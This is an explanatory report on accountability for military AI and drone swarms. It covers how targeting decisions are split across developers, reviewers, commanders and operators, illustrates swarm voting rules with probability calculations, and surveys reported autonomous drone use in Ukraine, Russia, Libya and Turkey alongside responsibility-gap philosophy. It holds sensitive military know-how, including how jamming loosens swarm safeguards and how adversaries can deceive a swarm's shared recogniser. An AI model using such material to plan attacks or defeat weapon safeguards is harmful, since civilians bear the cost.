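# Governance of military AI systems that distribute decisions across many actors

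## What does it mean for a weapon's decisions to be shared among many people?

Strikes that use armed drones or AI targeting systems result from choices made by many people, often months apart and in different organisations. Engineers train the software that recognises a target, officials test and buy it, lawyers check it, a planner sets the mission, a commander orders it and an operator launches the weapon. Governance of these systems means the rules, checks and institutions that states use to try to keep those choices lawful and to find out who should be held responsible when a strike goes wrong.

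People have long shared decisions in war; an artillery strike, for example, involves many people. With autonomous weapons, however, software does part of the target selection, and the people who shaped that software finished their work before anyone knew which vehicles would be where.

### Drones, autonomous weapons and targeting software

In the simplest case, the person steering a remotely piloted drone makes every decision about targets and force, as the news channel Anews noted in a November 2026 explainer.

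An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has a very similar definition. DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that under this definition, a weapon still counts as autonomous when an operator watches it and can override it, so long as it can select and engage targets without further input.

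Autonomous weapons predate the debate about them. The lawyer Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980 and detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself. It is used where civilians are mostly absent. Machine learning is now expanding the range of targets these weapons can attack and the places they can be used. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area until it finds a target) that can reportedly choose and attack targets with no operator involved.

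When an autonomous weapon "selects" a target, the usual understanding is that a person has named a category, such as enemy armoured vehicles, and the machine searches an area for a member of it. The machine does not draw up its own list of enemies. Sari argues that people and other systems at headquarters do most of the work of narrowing down targets and the weapon does only the last step, so calling selection fully automated leaves out the human part.

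On the American view, the same hardware can also be either semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is used. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to fellow diplomats, gives the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. The missile is a semi-autonomous weapon when an operator picks out one tank and fires at it, and an autonomous one when the operator sends it to loiter and find a tank on its own. The characterisation that states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) settled on in September 2026 depends instead on what a system is capable of, as the chair explained in a session that the United Nations transcribed.

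A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or actions, while a person formally decides. Sari distinguishes it from autonomous weapons because it applies no force itself. But calling it decision support doesn't establish how much a person still decides if they approve whatever the software ranks first.

A drone group, or swarm, consists of several drones that coordinate with one another, so that the group's action depends on more than one machine. Numbers alone don't make one. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine sent roughly 100 drones against Russian airbases in Operation Spider's Web, reportedly with one pilot per drone. Burak Oktenli, in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), therefore calls it a feat of coordination rather than of machine autonomy. (The Just Security account gives the machines a larger part: operators chose the final targets, but the drones could adjust their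 course and prioritise targets by onboard vision even without a signal.)

In *Swarm Robotics*, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) distinguish command, control and coordination in groups of drones that coordinate among themselves. Command is the orders people give, control is the algorithms that distribute tasks among the machines, and coordination is how the drones carry out those tasks together, for instance by following a leader or by voting. They reported that no swarm was yet operational, but their main point still holds. Nobody can steer each member of a large group by hand, so human involvement has to shift to the group as a whole. Somebody also has to choose in advance the composition rule that combines several machines' readings into one decision to strike or hold.

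### From the first photograph to the inquiry

Building a drone that recognises military vehicles begins with somebody collecting pictures, and rule-makers have said least about this step. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the CCW's expert group that a later version has replaced, has a line about reducing bias in data sets but little else on how to gather them. It says much more about the later steps: realistic simulations, legal reviews, fresh reviews of modifications that significantly affect how the weapon finds and engages targets, training for operators, and internal procedures for investigating incidents. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (Directive 3000.09) does require data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. But a buyer may never see the pictures. Before states adopted the September 2026 text, Turkey stated its understanding that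 nothing in it requires anyone to share source code or training data sets, according to the same United Nations transcript.

In the United States, decisions about which weapons to buy are moving closer to the people who will use them. Project Agincourt, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth established in September 2026, would give regional commanders more freedom to choose autonomous systems for their own needs, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. It is too early to tell whether this will bring better knowledge of the battlefield into those decisions or leave less time for testing and review.

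The software also changes after review. Engineers send updates, and they now write some of the code with AI, which adds another source of code that someone has to check. Under Pentagon guidance in force since 8 September 2026, teams must record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use for this, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

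Once the mission begins, information quickly goes out of date. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm at a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The formation that someone approved as a target no longer exists, which raises the question of whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) puts the general problem more starkly in its June 2026 paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*: users of these weapons likely will not know who or what they will hit, or when and where.

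At each step, then, a different person decides, and with different knowledge.

| Step | Who decides | What they decide | What they can know at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data team at the developer or in the military | Which vehicles, places and seasons to photograph, and how to label them | What is in the pictures; not where the weapon will fly |
| Training | The developer's engineers | What the recogniser learns, and how to trade missed targets against false alarms | Error rates on pictures they held back; little about the eventual battlefield |
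| Testing | Test team at the firm or ministry | Which conditions to try, and what score is good enough | Performance in the conditions they thought of |
| Purchase | Procurement officials, sometimes with frontline units | Which system to buy, and who may change it later | Test reports and the seller's claims; perhaps not the training data |
| Legal review | Government lawyers | Whether some or all uses would be unlawful | The intended uses, and the test record of the version in front of them |
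| Software update | Engineers, and whoever accepts the new version | What to change, and whether the change calls for a new review | Results on the tests they ran; often nothing about the next mission |
| Mission planning | Planner, with legal advice | Area, time window and type of target | Intelligence up to a certain hour, and the system's stated limits |
| Launch | Commander and operator | Whether to go now | The latest picture of the area; not which object the weapon will strike |
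| Supervision | Operator | Whether to stop or let it continue | Whatever the screen shows, for as long as the link holds |
| Investigation | Inquiry officers, possibly prosecutors | What happened, and who should answer for it | The outcome, testimony, wreckage and whatever the system recorded |

The people who know the road mostly take the recogniser on trust, while those who understand it best have never seen the road. The only person who ever combines the two kinds of knowledge may be an investigator, after someone has died or something has burned.

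### Five drones and a truck

The following strike is hypothetical. A firm trains recognition software on pictures of military and civilian vehicles, and warns its customer that the software performs worse in dust and poor light. The defence ministry tests it, finds that it meets the agreed standard, and approves it for use against military vehicles in open country.

Months later a planner has good intelligence that an enemy supply column will use a rural road. He sets an area of four kilometres by two, a window from five to six in the morning, and military trucks as the target type. The night before the mission, the firm sends a software update that is meant to improve recognition at dawn and did better than the old version in the firm's own tests. The unit installs it, as its standing instructions require. In the morning the commander gives the order and an operator launches five drones,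 which share what they see. At 5:40 the operator's screen shows a match. He has no reason to doubt it and does not intervene. The drones destroy the truck, which turns out to belong to a farmer carrying water to his animals.

No one broke an obvious rule. The firm disclosed the weakness and tried to fix it. The ministry tested what it bought. The planner set tight limits based on good information, and the commander and the operator used an approved weapon within those limits. Each of them might have done something better, but that is far from breaking a rule. Yet if the planner had picked a later hour, or the unit had waited a day before installing the update, the farmer might well still have his truck.

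This case leaves several facts open because the verdict may depend on them: how the five drones combined their readings, whether the old version would have made the same mistake, whether the update was big enough to need a new legal review, and how many seconds the operator had.

Philosophers use "the problem of many hands" to describe the difficulty of finding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed a little. Some go further and claim there is a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, whose work the Lieber Institute article summarises, gives four reasons why accountability becomes difficult: the number of actors involved, "from coders to commanders"; unsettled law; unpredictable software; and a system whose behaviour a commander can hardly foresee when committing to its use. Each applies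 to the farmer's truck, at least to some degree.

### The rules on attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to the five drones as it would to a rifle. *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (ICRC, 2017) lists three basic rules for carrying out attacks. They appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and also bind states as customary law.

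Distinction means the parties to a conflict must always tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. They may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives.

Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The comparison depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on how the strike turned out.

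The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take feasible steps to avoid, or at least minimize, civilian harm.

The principle of distinction exists to prevent strikes on civilian objects like the farmer's truck. Proportionality has little bearing here because, as Sari points out, it applies to attacks on military objectives, so the attacker has to verify the target before there is anything to weigh. Most of the argument is therefore about precautions, and experts disagree about what they require. On Sari's account, the ICRC's position is that the user must complete the verification before launching the weapon. Sari himself argues that the duty attaches to the actual object under attack, and so remains open until someone or something has identified that object.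 Both readings raise problems in this case, because the planner had only a type of truck to verify before launch, and the drones were doing the looking by the time there was a particular truck.

### Oversight, accountability and arms control

People who call for "human control" over such weapons may be asking for oversight, accountability or arms control, which are quite different. Oversight means keeping a weapon within bounds before and during its use, and includes testing, legal review, the planner's limits and the operator's power to stop the weapon. Accountability means that someone answers afterwards to a court, a superior or the victims. Arms control consists of limits that states agree on.

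The planner's one-hour window shows how easily oversight, accountability and arms control can be confused. He exercises oversight when he chooses the window, and he is held accountable when an inquiry later asks why he didn't choose half an hour. The ICRC also wants a treaty to restrict how long and how widely autonomous weapons may operate, and if states agreed to that, the window would become a matter of arms control. Weapons reviews cause similar confusion. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review new weapons, but the reviews are a form of oversight because each state conducts its own.

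Keeping them apart matters because one can succeed while another fails. A court could convict the commander without correcting the training data that will cause the next recogniser to make errors. Engineers could build an incorruptible log into every drone, which would greatly help an investigator, but as Oktenli warns in the Lieber Institute article, a log cannot by itself establish that what the sensors observed was true. In arms control, Anews reported that the CCW's members agreed in November 2026 to two more years of expert work without deciding whether the result will be binding.

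Oversight seems to need a person in a position to notice the error and stop it. Accountability needs a person whose choice a court or a superior can judge, and arms control needs states that can describe what they have agreed to limit. It is hard to identify any of these in the case of the five drones. Which of the three, if any, can work when no one person makes the decision?

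## How do drone groups and targeting networks divide a decision?

Engineers and commanders choose the composition rule for the five drones, which determines how many must recognise a truck before any may hit it. That choice may well affect the farmer more than anything the operator does at 5:40.

### Three composition rules

Burak Oktenli describes three rules for dividing a decision among drones in his Lieber Institute article. The first allows a small group to engage only when every member has reached its own threshold for recognising the target. The second counts an operation as a success when enough of its members reach their targets, and the designers accept that many won't. The third has one lead drone coordinate while the rest follow it.

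He argues that each rule leads to a different kind of inquiry afterwards. If every member had to confirm, investigators can trace the confirmations one by one. If only a certain number had to confirm, responsibility spreads over the whole group, because no single drone's conduct shows whether the operation was lawful. If the group followed a leader, investigators look at who set the leader's parameters and whether that person understood what the followers would then do. A leader is also a weak point, because an enemy who deceives it deceives the whole group.

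Other writers divide the subject differently from Oktenli. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes centralised groups with one controller, hierarchical groups with layers of controllers, groups that reach consensus by vote or auction, and emergent groups, whose behaviour arises as the members react to each other. Emergent groups fit badly into Oktenli's scheme because their designers choose how each drone responds to its neighbours, and nobody chooses a threshold for the group.

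Oktenli's second rule also has a gap. Under it, an operation succeeds when enough drones reach their targets, which limits losses but leaves open how many drones must agree that a truck is military before one of them attacks it. A hundred drones could each strike based on their own assessment, and the commander could still call the raid a success if forty got through. The number of drones that must agree is what matters to the farmer, so the calculation below treats "enough members" as a vote.

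### What five confirmations are worth

Suppose that each of the five drones has a 0.05 probability of mistaking the farmer's truck for a military one, and that the drones err independently. The number is invented, but it makes the rules easy to compare.

If all five must agree, a mistaken strike needs five simultaneous errors, which has probability $0.05^5$, or about 0.0000003. If three of the five suffice, the probability is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five errors:

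$$10(0.05)^3(0.95)^2 + 5(0.05)^4(0.95) + (0.05)^5 \approx 0.0012$$

With a leader, only the leader's reading counts, so the probability of a mistaken strike stays at 0.05. If any one drone may act alone, the truck survives only when all five identify it correctly, so the probability rises to $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 0.23.

Requiring all five drones to agree appears to give almost perfect protection here, with one mistaken strike for every 3.2 million such trucks. But strict rules also let real targets escape. If each drone independently recognises a genuine military truck nine times out of ten, all five will agree only 59% of the time, while at least three will agree 99% of the time. Commanders who repeatedly see enemy supplies get through therefore have a good reason to ask for a looser rule.

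The bigger problem is the assumption that the drones' judgments are independent. All five carry the same model, with the same training and updates, and are viewing the scene through the same dust at dawn. Kayser and Pletsch recall an algorithm that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but learned to detect snow instead, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. Five copies of that algorithm would all mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf.

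So let one fifth of each drone's error probability come from a shared cause. With probability 0.01 the cause is present and all five drones err together. The rest of the time each errs on its own with probability of about 0.0404, which keeps its overall error rate at 0.05. The probability that all five wrongly agree is now

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0404^5 \approx 0.01$$

That is about 32,000 times higher than before. Nearly all of it comes from the shared 0.01, because the chance of five separate mistakes at once adds only about one ten-millionth.

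| Composition rule | Mistaken strike, independent errors | Mistaken strike, one fifth of error shared |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 0.0000003 | 0.0100 |
| Three of five suffice | 0.0012 | 0.0106 |
| The leader decides | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Any one may act | 0.23 | 0.19 |

(The last row improves slightly because shared errors fall on the same occasions instead of spreading out.)

The one-fifth share of error, like the 0.05 error rate, is invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If only a hundredth of the error were shared, a unanimous mistake would still be about 1,600 times more likely than the independent calculation suggests. A tester who flies one drone at a time can't detect the shared error, because each drone errs 5% of the time in both columns. Testers need to test the drones together, in conditions that might fool them all.

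Requiring more confirmations is therefore a much weaker safeguard than it sounds. With the shared cause, two drones that must agree make a mistaken strike with probability 0.0116. Five drones lower this to 0.0100, and fifty would leave it there. A confirmation that can fail for different reasons would help, such as one from a heat sensor, a model that another firm trained on other pictures, or a person who looks at the video before seeing the software's label.

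Communication between the drones can spread errors. Kayser and Pletsch warn of error cascades, in which one drone's malfunction changes how the others behave. The five drones in the example share what they see, so if the second drone receives the first's match before making its own assessment, its confirmation partly depends on the first. An enemy can also create a shared cause of error deliberately. Oktenli describes an adversary who spends weeks feeding a group a slowly distorted picture of its surroundings, which would lead all five drones to agree on the same mistake.

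### What Ukraine and Russia have in the field

In September 2026, the United States announced its own command for autonomous warfare. Reuters reported that day, in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, that drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. This estimate covers drones of every kind, so it is very limited evidence about autonomy.

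The best-documented autonomy in this war pairs one person with one drone. An operator marks a target on the video, and software steers the drone to it if the link fails in the last seconds. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, told Business Insider that many Ukrainian drones have this "target lock". HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* and UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* both relay that interview, so they count as one source. His account has other support. The company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module, the TFL-1, that fits several types of drone, and *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an industry that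 makes such modules for drones ranging from small racing types to long-range ones.

None of this involves drones polling one another, since a pilot who confirms his own target doesn't wait for other drones to agree. That makes Oktenli's first attribution doubtful. He writes that small Ukrainian drone teams early in the war worked close to the rule that every member must confirm, and he credits the Geneva Centre for Security Policy for the description, but he names no unit or threshold.

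Oktenli relies on CSIS for his second rule, "enough members suffice", and takes its work to show Ukraine moving towards groups that can succeed as long as enough drones survive. Some CSIS evidence points the other way. Its researcher Kateryna Bondar found that crews using AI-guided drones often need only one or two per target, where they used to send eight or nine, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). Sending nine drones in the hope that one arrives clearly follows Oktenli's rule, but by her numbers better guidance is making this less necessary, at least against single targets.

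Oktenli, citing analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London, says the third rule, with a leader and followers, describes Russian long-range strikes. Bondar, in *Inside Russia's plan to build autonomous drone swarms*, argues that Russia is well on its way to swarms, but the more specific claims concern individual drones. According to Bondar, Ukrainian military sources told Western media in December 2024 that Russia had begun to put AI into its Shahed-136 strike drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports a Ukrainian claim from October 2026 that Russia now uses a reconnaissance drone called Koshchei with AI and obstacle avoidance. Both claims come from Russia's enemy, and neither concerns a lead drone. Oktenli may be right about the Russian strikes, but his three rules are more useful for thinking about design than for describing who does what.

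Operation Spider's Web probably wasn't a swarm, though it is often cited as one, since each drone reportedly had its own pilot. It did involve some machine autonomy, however. Ukraine said that when some of the drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads armed automatically once they detected a target, UNIAN reports. A person had chosen the airbase for those drones, but software may have found the aircraft. Ukraine claims hits on 41 Russian aircraft but hasn't said how many were made by drones that a pilot was still guiding. "Coordination without autonomy" therefore fairly describes the plan and the drones that kept their link.

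Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, interviewed at least a hundred experts and saw no evidence of true swarming anywhere. Their strict standard requires drones to maintain a common picture and divide up targets among themselves, with no central controller or leader, so that losing any one drone changes little. Bates runs a start-up that licenses swarming software, which gives her a reason to set a standard that existing products don't meet. The standard is still sensible, and it excludes a hundred drones that follow a script under one operator.

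The best candidate for a leaderless drone group is a Turkish swarm of Kargu loitering munitions. TurDef's *Single-drone era ends as STM tests live swarm strike* reports that in a live-fire trial, 20 Kargus flew to the area under one operator's supervision, split into three groups and hit several targets at the same time. The defence news site describes the architecture as consistent with a leaderless group. The trial shows that the drones can divide up a task, but they attacked designated targets on a firing range, so it is little evidence of how they would resolve a disagreement over whether a farmer's truck is a target.

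### Two reports of machines that killed on their own

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has already attacked people also involves the Kargu. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, relays at second hand a 2021 United Nations report that a Kargu-2 in Libya in 2020, once programmed and activated by a person, identified, tracked and attacked members of the Libyan National Army without human intervention. Whether it did so without an operator remains in dispute. Kayser and Pletsch explain that such disputes are hard to settle because many manufacturers advertise an autonomous mode, and outsiders can hardly verify which functions the machine performed and which a person did.

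A second claim surfaced in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that around the middle of 2024 ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to the front near Chasiv Yar, switched to a "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever enemy objects they found, with no link to an operator. There was no video of the attack. Piloted drones later found destroyed equipment and dead soldiers, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*, and the developers inferred that the test had worked. This is weak evidence, because battlefield wreckage doesn't show which weapon caused it. Kokhanovskyy calls the test a one-off, and Kyiv hasn't confirmed it.

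Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal systems against people in combat. This ignores the Libyan claim. The article describes the ten drones as a small swarm, but neither account describes them communicating with one another. If each drone attacked based on its own assessment, the group followed the rule in the bottom row of the table.

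Ukraine officially prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. This seems to conflict with target lock, which operates in that stage, and with the defence ministry's praise for the LITAVR, a drone that identifies its target and guides itself until impact. The ban makes more sense if it covers the decision to strike but not the steering. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of Ukraine's 21st unmanned systems battalion describes a similar division in the RBC-Ukraine report, saying that drones can lock on and follow a target over the last few metres but a person gives the final command.

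Some of the newest autonomy only controls movement. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2 December 2026) reported that a Ukrainian brigade had tested AI navigation on ground robots during a combat mission. A robot that drives itself to the front raises fewer questions about targeting than a drone that looks for targets, though the same pressure from the enemy has prompted much of this work.

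### How jamming moves the decision

Electronic warfare is one of the main reasons militaries want autonomous functions, as UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* explains. Jammers can cut off satellite navigation, the video feed and the command link, but software can make up for each loss. Some drones, for example, navigate by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps. Each time software fills in like this, someone has already made a choice that the operator would otherwise have made during the flight.

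How much earlier depends on when the link fails. If the operator has already marked a truck, his choice stands, and he loses only the ability to change it. The link can fail without jamming. Ukraine's Hornet strike drone communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive sometimes breaks the connection. A commander who sends Hornets knows before launch that nobody may be able to call off the attack in its last seconds.

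If the link fails before anyone has marked a target, much more of the decision passes from the operator to the drone and the people who prepared it. One expert whom UNN interviewed expects operators to guide a drone to the target area, where it would search for and identify the target by itself if it lost contact. In the same report, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman says the drone's computer compares camera images with examples uploaded beforehand, so the people who chose the examples have largely decided what will count as a target. If jamming had begun at 5:35 in the farmer's truck case, the operator would have had nothing on his screen at 5:40, and the outcome would have depended on the firm's photographs, the previous night's update and the composition rule.

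Jamming can also change the composition rule itself, because drones must communicate to vote. Suppose a strike requires matches from three of five drones, and two drones lose contact. If the software still requires three matches, all three remaining drones must agree, and the probability of a mistaken strike falls from 0.0012 to about 0.0001, assuming independent errors. If it instead requires a majority of the drones still in contact, two matches are enough and the probability rises to about 0.007. In the worst case, jamming isolates all five drones and each counts as a majority of one, so any drone may act alone and the probability of a mistaken strike rises to 0.23.

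People at the launch site might not know which version they had. *BLADE-SWARM Governance Node* (2026), a proposed design from a Georgetown University author, addresses this kind of problem by having a quorum certify decisions and by providing for a safe halt, which presumably means that the group holds fire when too few members can agree. The paper comes with a simulator and a formal specification, but how the design would perform against real jamming is an open question. An enemy can also stop the attack by jamming the vote, so commanders will be tempted to switch the safeguard off.

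### Networks that join sensors, models and staff

Targeting networks divide the decision between software and headquarters staff. The best known is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a programme that uses AI to interpret drone video. Kayser and Pletsch report that, according to public records of its subcontracts, Project Maven had expanded by 2023 to satellite images, radar, social media and captured enemy material. They also cite an American intelligence agency's statement that a "military partner" had deployed Maven in Ukraine.

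These networks work in stages. Sensors collect images and signals, and models flag the objects in them that resemble targets. The network merges these detections into a shared map, where analysts check and prioritise them. Other software then matches targets with weapons. The US Army's FIRESTORM, for instance, recommends what to fire based on the terrain, the available weapons and their distance, and the number of other threats. An operator can pass on the order within seconds. Palantir, an American software company, has demonstrated a version in which the commander types questions to a chatbot, which suggests weapons, routes and courses of action. A journalist who watched the demonstration observed that the human seemed to do little more than ask the chatbot what to do and approve its answers. A sales demonstration isn't evidence of how staff behave in war, and in 2023 it was unclear whether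 anyone had used the product in a conflict.

Such a network formally resembles the rule that every member must confirm, because either the analyst or the commander can stop the strike. But its members work in sequence, and the value of each confirmation depends on what that person sees. Suppose that a model wrongly flags the farmer's truck with probability 0.05. An analyst watches the original video and misses one in ten such errors, and then a commander watches it independently and also misses one in ten. The probability of a mistaken strike is 0.0005. Now suppose that the commander sees only a symbol on a map, which the analyst has approved. He can't detect an error from the symbol, so the probability is 0.005. If the analyst is also too busy to watch the video and trusts the label, the probability rises to 0.05. In all three cases the model, the analyst and the commander have formally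 confirmed the target, and an investigator could tell the cases apart only from a record of what each person had on the screen.

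## Does sharing a decision leave nobody morally responsible?

If the investigators of the strike on the farmer's truck had a complete record, including every training picture, every test score and everything the operator saw, they could work out who caused what. They would still have to decide whether anyone deserves blame, and some philosophers think that perhaps nobody does.

"Responsible" has at least three meanings. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, illustrates them with a scientist who drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. If she stumbled because a fly got in her eye, she is causally responsible, since she was part of the chain of events. If she dropped it on purpose, she is also morally responsible, so others may rightly blame or punish her. Either way, she has role responsibility, the duties that come with her job, such as keeping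 the laboratory safe. The five drones are causally responsible for what happened to the truck, but it is disputed whether any person is morally responsible.

People give two arguments that nobody is responsible, and often treat them as one. The first, the problem of many hands, is based on the number of people involved and can arise without a computer. The second, the responsibility gap, is based on how the machine behaves, so it could arise even if a single engineer built a weapon and launched it herself.

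### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing, where many people write and combine the parts of a system. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they contributed substantially to it and knew, or should have known, where their contribution might lead.
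2. When many people bring about a harm together, each of them may have contributed too little or known too little.
3. In such cases no individual deserves blame, although the group plainly caused the harm.

In the farmer's case, whoever labelled the training pictures contributed very little. The planner contributed a lot, but he didn't know how the new software would handle a water tank in the dust. The software's engineers didn't know the road, and the operator saw only a match. Each of them has a fairly good excuse.

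However, the requirement of a substantial contribution looks doubtful, because each person's blame doesn't shrink as more people share it. If ten people knowingly push an occupied car off a cliff, each is fully to blame for the death. A small contribution is therefore not much of an excuse, and the argument depends mostly on ignorance, which excuses people only when they couldn't reasonably have known better.

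Often the difficulty is finding out who did what. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the barriers on the car deck weren't watertight. Several people were responsible, and investigators had to work out what each was responsible for and to what extent. Better records help with this kind of difficulty.

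But records don't always settle who is responsible. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a "discursive dilemma", in which a group reaches a decision that every member opposes. Suppose three officers must answer three questions before a strike. A majority decides each question, and the strike can go ahead only if all three answers are yes.

| | Is it a military vehicle? | Is it inside the approved area? | Is it clear of civilians? | Would this officer strike? |
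|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lawyer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Commander | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The strike goes ahead |

A perfect record of this decision would show that all three officers thought the strike was wrong and that it happened anyway. As with the drones, a composition rule can produce a mistake that nobody made individually. It would be odd to blame any of the officers for their answers. If anyone deserves blame, it is whoever decided to count votes question by question, and perhaps the officers too if they could see the result and went along with it.

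### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004, writing about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. Their argument, again in rough form, is:

1. A person deserves blame for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
2. Once someone activates a sufficiently autonomous weapon, neither its makers nor its users can foresee or control everything it does.
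3. The machine can't deserve blame either, since blame and punishment mean nothing to it.
4. So for some of the harms that such weapons do, nobody deserves blame.

The farmer's truck is a weak case for this argument. The drones didn't learn anything during the flight, and the firm had warned that dust and poor light made errors more likely. Everyone could therefore foresee this kind of mistake, even if not that the drones would hit this particular truck at 5:40. The case would support Matthias and Sparrow better if the update had improved every test score but also made the software read low sunlight on a water tank as a military marking, and no reasonable test would have revealed this. That kind of error would be a surprise, and it would be much harder to say who should have expected it.

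The size of the responsibility gap depends on how specific foresight must be for blame. The people in the second version knew that recognition software sometimes fails in ways that tests miss. The gap almost disappears if that general knowledge is enough, but it is large, and existed long before machine learning, if a person must foresee the particular failure.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also has a good counterexample to the claim that responsibility requires control. A driver who knows that she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and badly injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car at that moment, but most people would say she bears some responsibility because she knew the risk and chose to drive. A commander who launches a weapon that he knows can make mistakes is in a similar position. The chapter accepts that a responsibility gap may remain where nobody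 could have foreseen the consequences.

People who knowingly take a risk don't always deserve blame when things go wrong, and the comparison with the driver goes a little too far if it suggests otherwise. A surgeon knowingly risks a patient's life, but we don't usually blame her if the patient dies of a known complication after a sensible and careful operation. Whether the commander is more like the driver or the surgeon depends on how reasonable the risk was. That depends on what he had heard about dust, how badly his side needed to hit the supply column that morning, and whether he could have waited for better light.

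The two arguments call for different remedies. Clear duties and a record of what each person saw help with the problem of many hands, but they do nothing about a weapon whose behaviour nobody could anticipate. For that, a military needs to test the weapon better, restrict it to a smaller area, or be willing not to use it. Even a perfectly predictable weapon could still be part of a failure like the ferry's, with responsibility spread across many people.

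### Four gaps instead of one

In 2021 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the responsibility gap into four kinds. Their categories are useful because people want to know more after a strike than who is to blame.

| Gap | What is missing | The farmer's truck |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame or punishment | Open only if everyone took reasonable care |
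| Moral accountability | People who understand the system well enough to explain their own part to others | The operator can say only that the screen showed a match |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain the decision to citizens and their institutions | The ministry can't explain the new software if the firm keeps the details secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Nobody at the unit seems to have had the job of checking the update before the mission |

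Sharing a decision among many people doesn't by itself create a culpability gap. If the planner had ignored a report of farm traffic on the road, he would be culpable, however many other people were involved. The gaps in accountability arise much more easily, because each person understands only their own part. They can also remain when somebody is clearly to blame. Punishing the planner would not help the ministry explain to the farmer why five drones misidentified his truck as a military one.

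Active responsibility is the most important of the four for prevention because it concerns what people do before anyone gets hurt. A long chain of developers, buyers and users makes it easy for each to assume that someone else has checked. The firm tested its update and the unit followed its instructions, so both could think they had done their part.

### Do human soldiers leave the same gap?

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that human soldiers don't meet. A soldier who attacks a vehicle that he genuinely believes is an enemy tank commits no war crime. When a normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians, the person who fired it isn't criminally responsible if he had no reason to suspect a fault. Heller concludes that a responsibility gap due to autonomous weapons matters only if it is "larger than the ones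 that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". He expects it to be smaller because he thinks machines will misidentify fewer targets.

His examples concern criminal law, but an honest and reasonable mistake is also a moral excuse. If a soldier with binoculars had mistaken the farmer's truck for a military one in the dust, many people would call it a tragedy and blame nobody.

The lawyer Marta Bo replied to Heller in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Harvard National Security Journal, 2025). She accepts that war already has an accountability gap but denies that anyone must tolerate it. She also thinks his comparison is flawed, partly because there are no good statistics on how often people make targeting errors, and partly because those errors rarely come from a human or a machine alone. People choose the training data and decide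 which patterns of behaviour count as suspicious, and the software's output then shapes what other people decide.

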